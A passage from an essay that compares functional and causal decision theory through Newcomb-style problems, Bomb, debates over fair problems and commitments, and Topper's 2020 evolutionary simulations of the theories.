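|---|---|---|---|---|
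| Everyone who enters the problem | $990,010 | $11,000 | −10^-24 × V | About −$100 |
| Those who see the million, or the bomb | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −V | −$100 |

In both problems, FDT does better on the first measure and CDT does better on the second. As in the dispute over Omega's $100, FDT's advantage on the first measure can't settle whether that measure is the right one.

The same difficulty affects the argument that any parent would be glad to hear of a daughter who follows FDT. MacAskill points out that what the parent should hope for depends on what the parent knows. A parent who can't see into the opaque box should hope that she takes only that box, but one who can see into it should hope that she takes both.

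Demski states the supporters' standard more exactly. He says that an agent should do best in expectation according to the prior for the decision problem. MacAskill objects that this gives absurd advice in simple cases. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. The prior still favours avocado. Demski answers that the prior ranks policies, and that eating whichever sandwich he turns out to like is a better policy than always eating avocado. This answers the objection and shows that the standard is coherent, but a critic can still ask why an agent who already sees the bomb should care about that standard.

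Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse over a whole lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT son of the same father exists and avoids the misery. A defender could reply that a family whose members all followed CDT would have died out, but this reply counts the interests of people who were never born.

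### Fair and unfair problems

Causal theorists have long said that one-boxers get rich because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can do this. They imagine a predictor who rewards only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which tells them to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Those people would win money, but not because they were rational. In Newcomb's problem, the payout depends on what people decide rather than on the theory they use, so a follower of any theory can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares call problems like this fair, and claim only that FDT does best in fair problems.

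They add that everyone can dismiss the alphabetical theory because it gives bad advice almost everywhere else. Dismissing FDT's winnings in the same way assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

MacAskill finds the argument weak because it lacks both a definition of the class of fair problems and an explanation of why that class matters. Using a different definition of fairness, a commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, argues that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair because its predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful act available. On this view, an act's usefulness depends on what it causes.

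The post tries to show by symmetry why unfair problems shouldn't count. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a predictor offers the agent $1,000 and adds $1,000,000 if a simulation of her takes both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The simulation believes that the ordinary problem is real. An FDT agent's simulation takes one box, so she gets only the $1,000. "Newcomb's Apology" reverses the rule, and two further predictors simply pay the followers of one theory:

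| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, perfect predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor pays followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor pays followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If all five problems count equally, FDT is ahead by $999,000 in total. This equals its lead in Newcomb's problem, because the differences in the other four cancel out in pairs.

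The cancelling depends on the equal weights, which are reasonable for imaginary predictors about whom nobody has any evidence. But real predictors might treat one kind of agent worse than another. Schwarz notes that in a world where somebody punished FDT agents, an engineer would be wise not to build one.

A better reason to treat Newcomb's problem differently is that an FDT agent can adapt to whatever rule the predictor announces. Suppose the predictor reverses the rule and fills the opaque box only for people she expects to take both boxes. An FDT agent who knows this takes both and gets $1,001,000, as a CDT agent does. The FDT agent does equally well in Newcomb's Revenge if nobody deceives the agent's simulation about which problem it is in. The fair problems are therefore those in which an agent who understands the rule can respond to it, a distinction worth drawing even without a formal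 definition.

Bomb is a fair problem by this standard, because nobody deceives the agent or her simulation and the predictor responds only to what she decides. FDT's supporters therefore can't dismiss it as unfair. They have to say that she does best by being someone who would take the left box, and that this makes taking the box right.

### Acts, dispositions and commitments

MacAskill denies that the second claim follows from the first. He distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, the standard of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks about nothing else will lose to one who follows rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as asking which procedure would earn an agent the most over her lifetime, and then calling an act right if that procedure recommends it. CDT and EDT judge acts directly,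 so on his reading FDT isn't really their rival. He also thinks none of the three theories is the right procedure to run, because nobody's brain could carry out their calculations at every moment.

He prefers what he calls Global CDT, which applies CDT's standard separately to acts, characters, habits and anything else one might evaluate. On this view, it can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be a cooperative person, if other people can tell what sort of person one is. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly describes Newcomb's problem as a case where a rational algorithm takes an irrational action. This is consistent because the algorithm and the action are judged separately. Another commenter found it baffling that anybody would prefer not to die in a desert and yet call the algorithm that leaves them there the better one. The first commenter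 replied by asking whether "better" meant better in one situation or better as a general way of deciding.

MacAskill reports that academic decision theorists mostly don't take FDT seriously, while many people in the rationalist community do. The academics' judgement is some evidence against FDT, but it isn't proof, and they hold it partly because they are more interested in which acts are rational than in what sort of agent to be.

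A 2026 proposal accepts the critics' use of the word "rational" but keeps FDT's advice, and renames the subject "commitment theory". The agent makes one general commitment, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. The rescued hitchhiker then agrees with the causal theorist that paying the driver is irrational, but pays anyway out of something like loyalty to her earlier self. In the bomb case, she weeps and curses the predictor but still takes the left box. This account does not require her to believe that she can change the past.

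The proposal's author thinks it improves on Global CDT by covering offers that nobody foresaw, such as Omega's request for $100. A person may never have formed a disposition about such offers, but a commitment to do whatever would have been worth committing to applies even in situations the person never considered.

This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but I doubt it makes the bomb easier to justify.

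Either the commitment binds the agent and she has no decision left to make, or it leaves her free and she must ask again why she should burn. The author treats this as a question of psychology. People do get up early because they told themselves to the night before, and whether anyone could keep such a promise if it meant dying is an empirical question. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* is more sceptical, even about small resolutions, because someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them.

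A separate problem arises if the predictor ran the simulation before the agent made a general commitment. CDT then gives the agent no reason to include that prediction in the commitment, whereas FDT makes no exception for earlier predictions. The proposal's author replies that hardly anyone has this problem, because nobody has predicted our earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That is true of ordinary life, but the agent in Bomb faces such a predictor.

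### An evolutionary test

If refusing blackmail and cooperating with one's twin are so beneficial, we might expect evolution to favour agents who do both. Schwarz thinks evolution could achieve this without FDT, by changing what agents want. A proud CDT agent would rather suffer than give in to a blackmailer. If two prisoners each mind the other's sentence as much as their own, staying silent is never worse for either than confessing. Such agents still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

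*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tests the theories against each other in simulated populations. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, and those who earned more are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Another 0.1% change to a random type.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who stand in for CDT agents. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents work out that they should cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. In the first generation, their expected score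 is 6.8 points a round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they go on to take over the population.

When Topper varied the conditions, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents at a signal accuracy of 60% or less, but eventually won at about 65%. They also won when CDT agents started with a large majority, provided there were mutations. Without mutations, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

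The second game is transparent Newcomb, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. FDT agents quickly displace CDT agents, even if the whole population starts out following CDT. Topper also ran six trials with random prizes and random accuracies above 50%, and FDT quickly dominated in three of them. If the predictor is inaccurate enough, or the prizes are close enough in size, FDT agents also take both boxes, so selection favors neither theory.

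In the last game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two-thirds of the average. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly the target on average. The population settles at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents.

These outcomes depend a good deal on how Topper set up the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a type with no decision theory, programmed to cooperate when the signal shows that its opponent is the same type and to defect otherwise, would behave like the FDT agents and spread just as fast. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity, but updateless EDT would match FDT in this game and in transparent Newcomb. The study therefore supports conditional cooperation more than FDT's reasoning about functions.

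The guessing game handicaps CDT more directly. Its CDT agents ignore one another when they estimate the average, which Topper admits is a shallow model of them. CDT doesn't require agents to do this. If the CDT agents correctly predicted one another's guesses, both groups would guess 20 in the first round and be right.

In transparent Newcomb, the payoffs determine the result before the simulation starts. An FDT agent expects 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round, and a CDT agent expects 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. Selection acts on the average payoff over everyone who enters the problem, and nobody denies that FDT wins on that measure. The simulation does illustrate the advantage of being an agent who pays up, as Topper hoped it would for sceptics. But it couldn't test the choice that critics object to most, which is taking the left box in Bomb after seeing a bomb in it.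 If Topper's 3,000 agents played Bomb for 100 rounds in each of 100 generations, they would play 30 million times. Agents willing to take the left box would save $100 nearly every time and spread through the population, and the expected number of them ever to see a bomb would be 3 × 10^-17.
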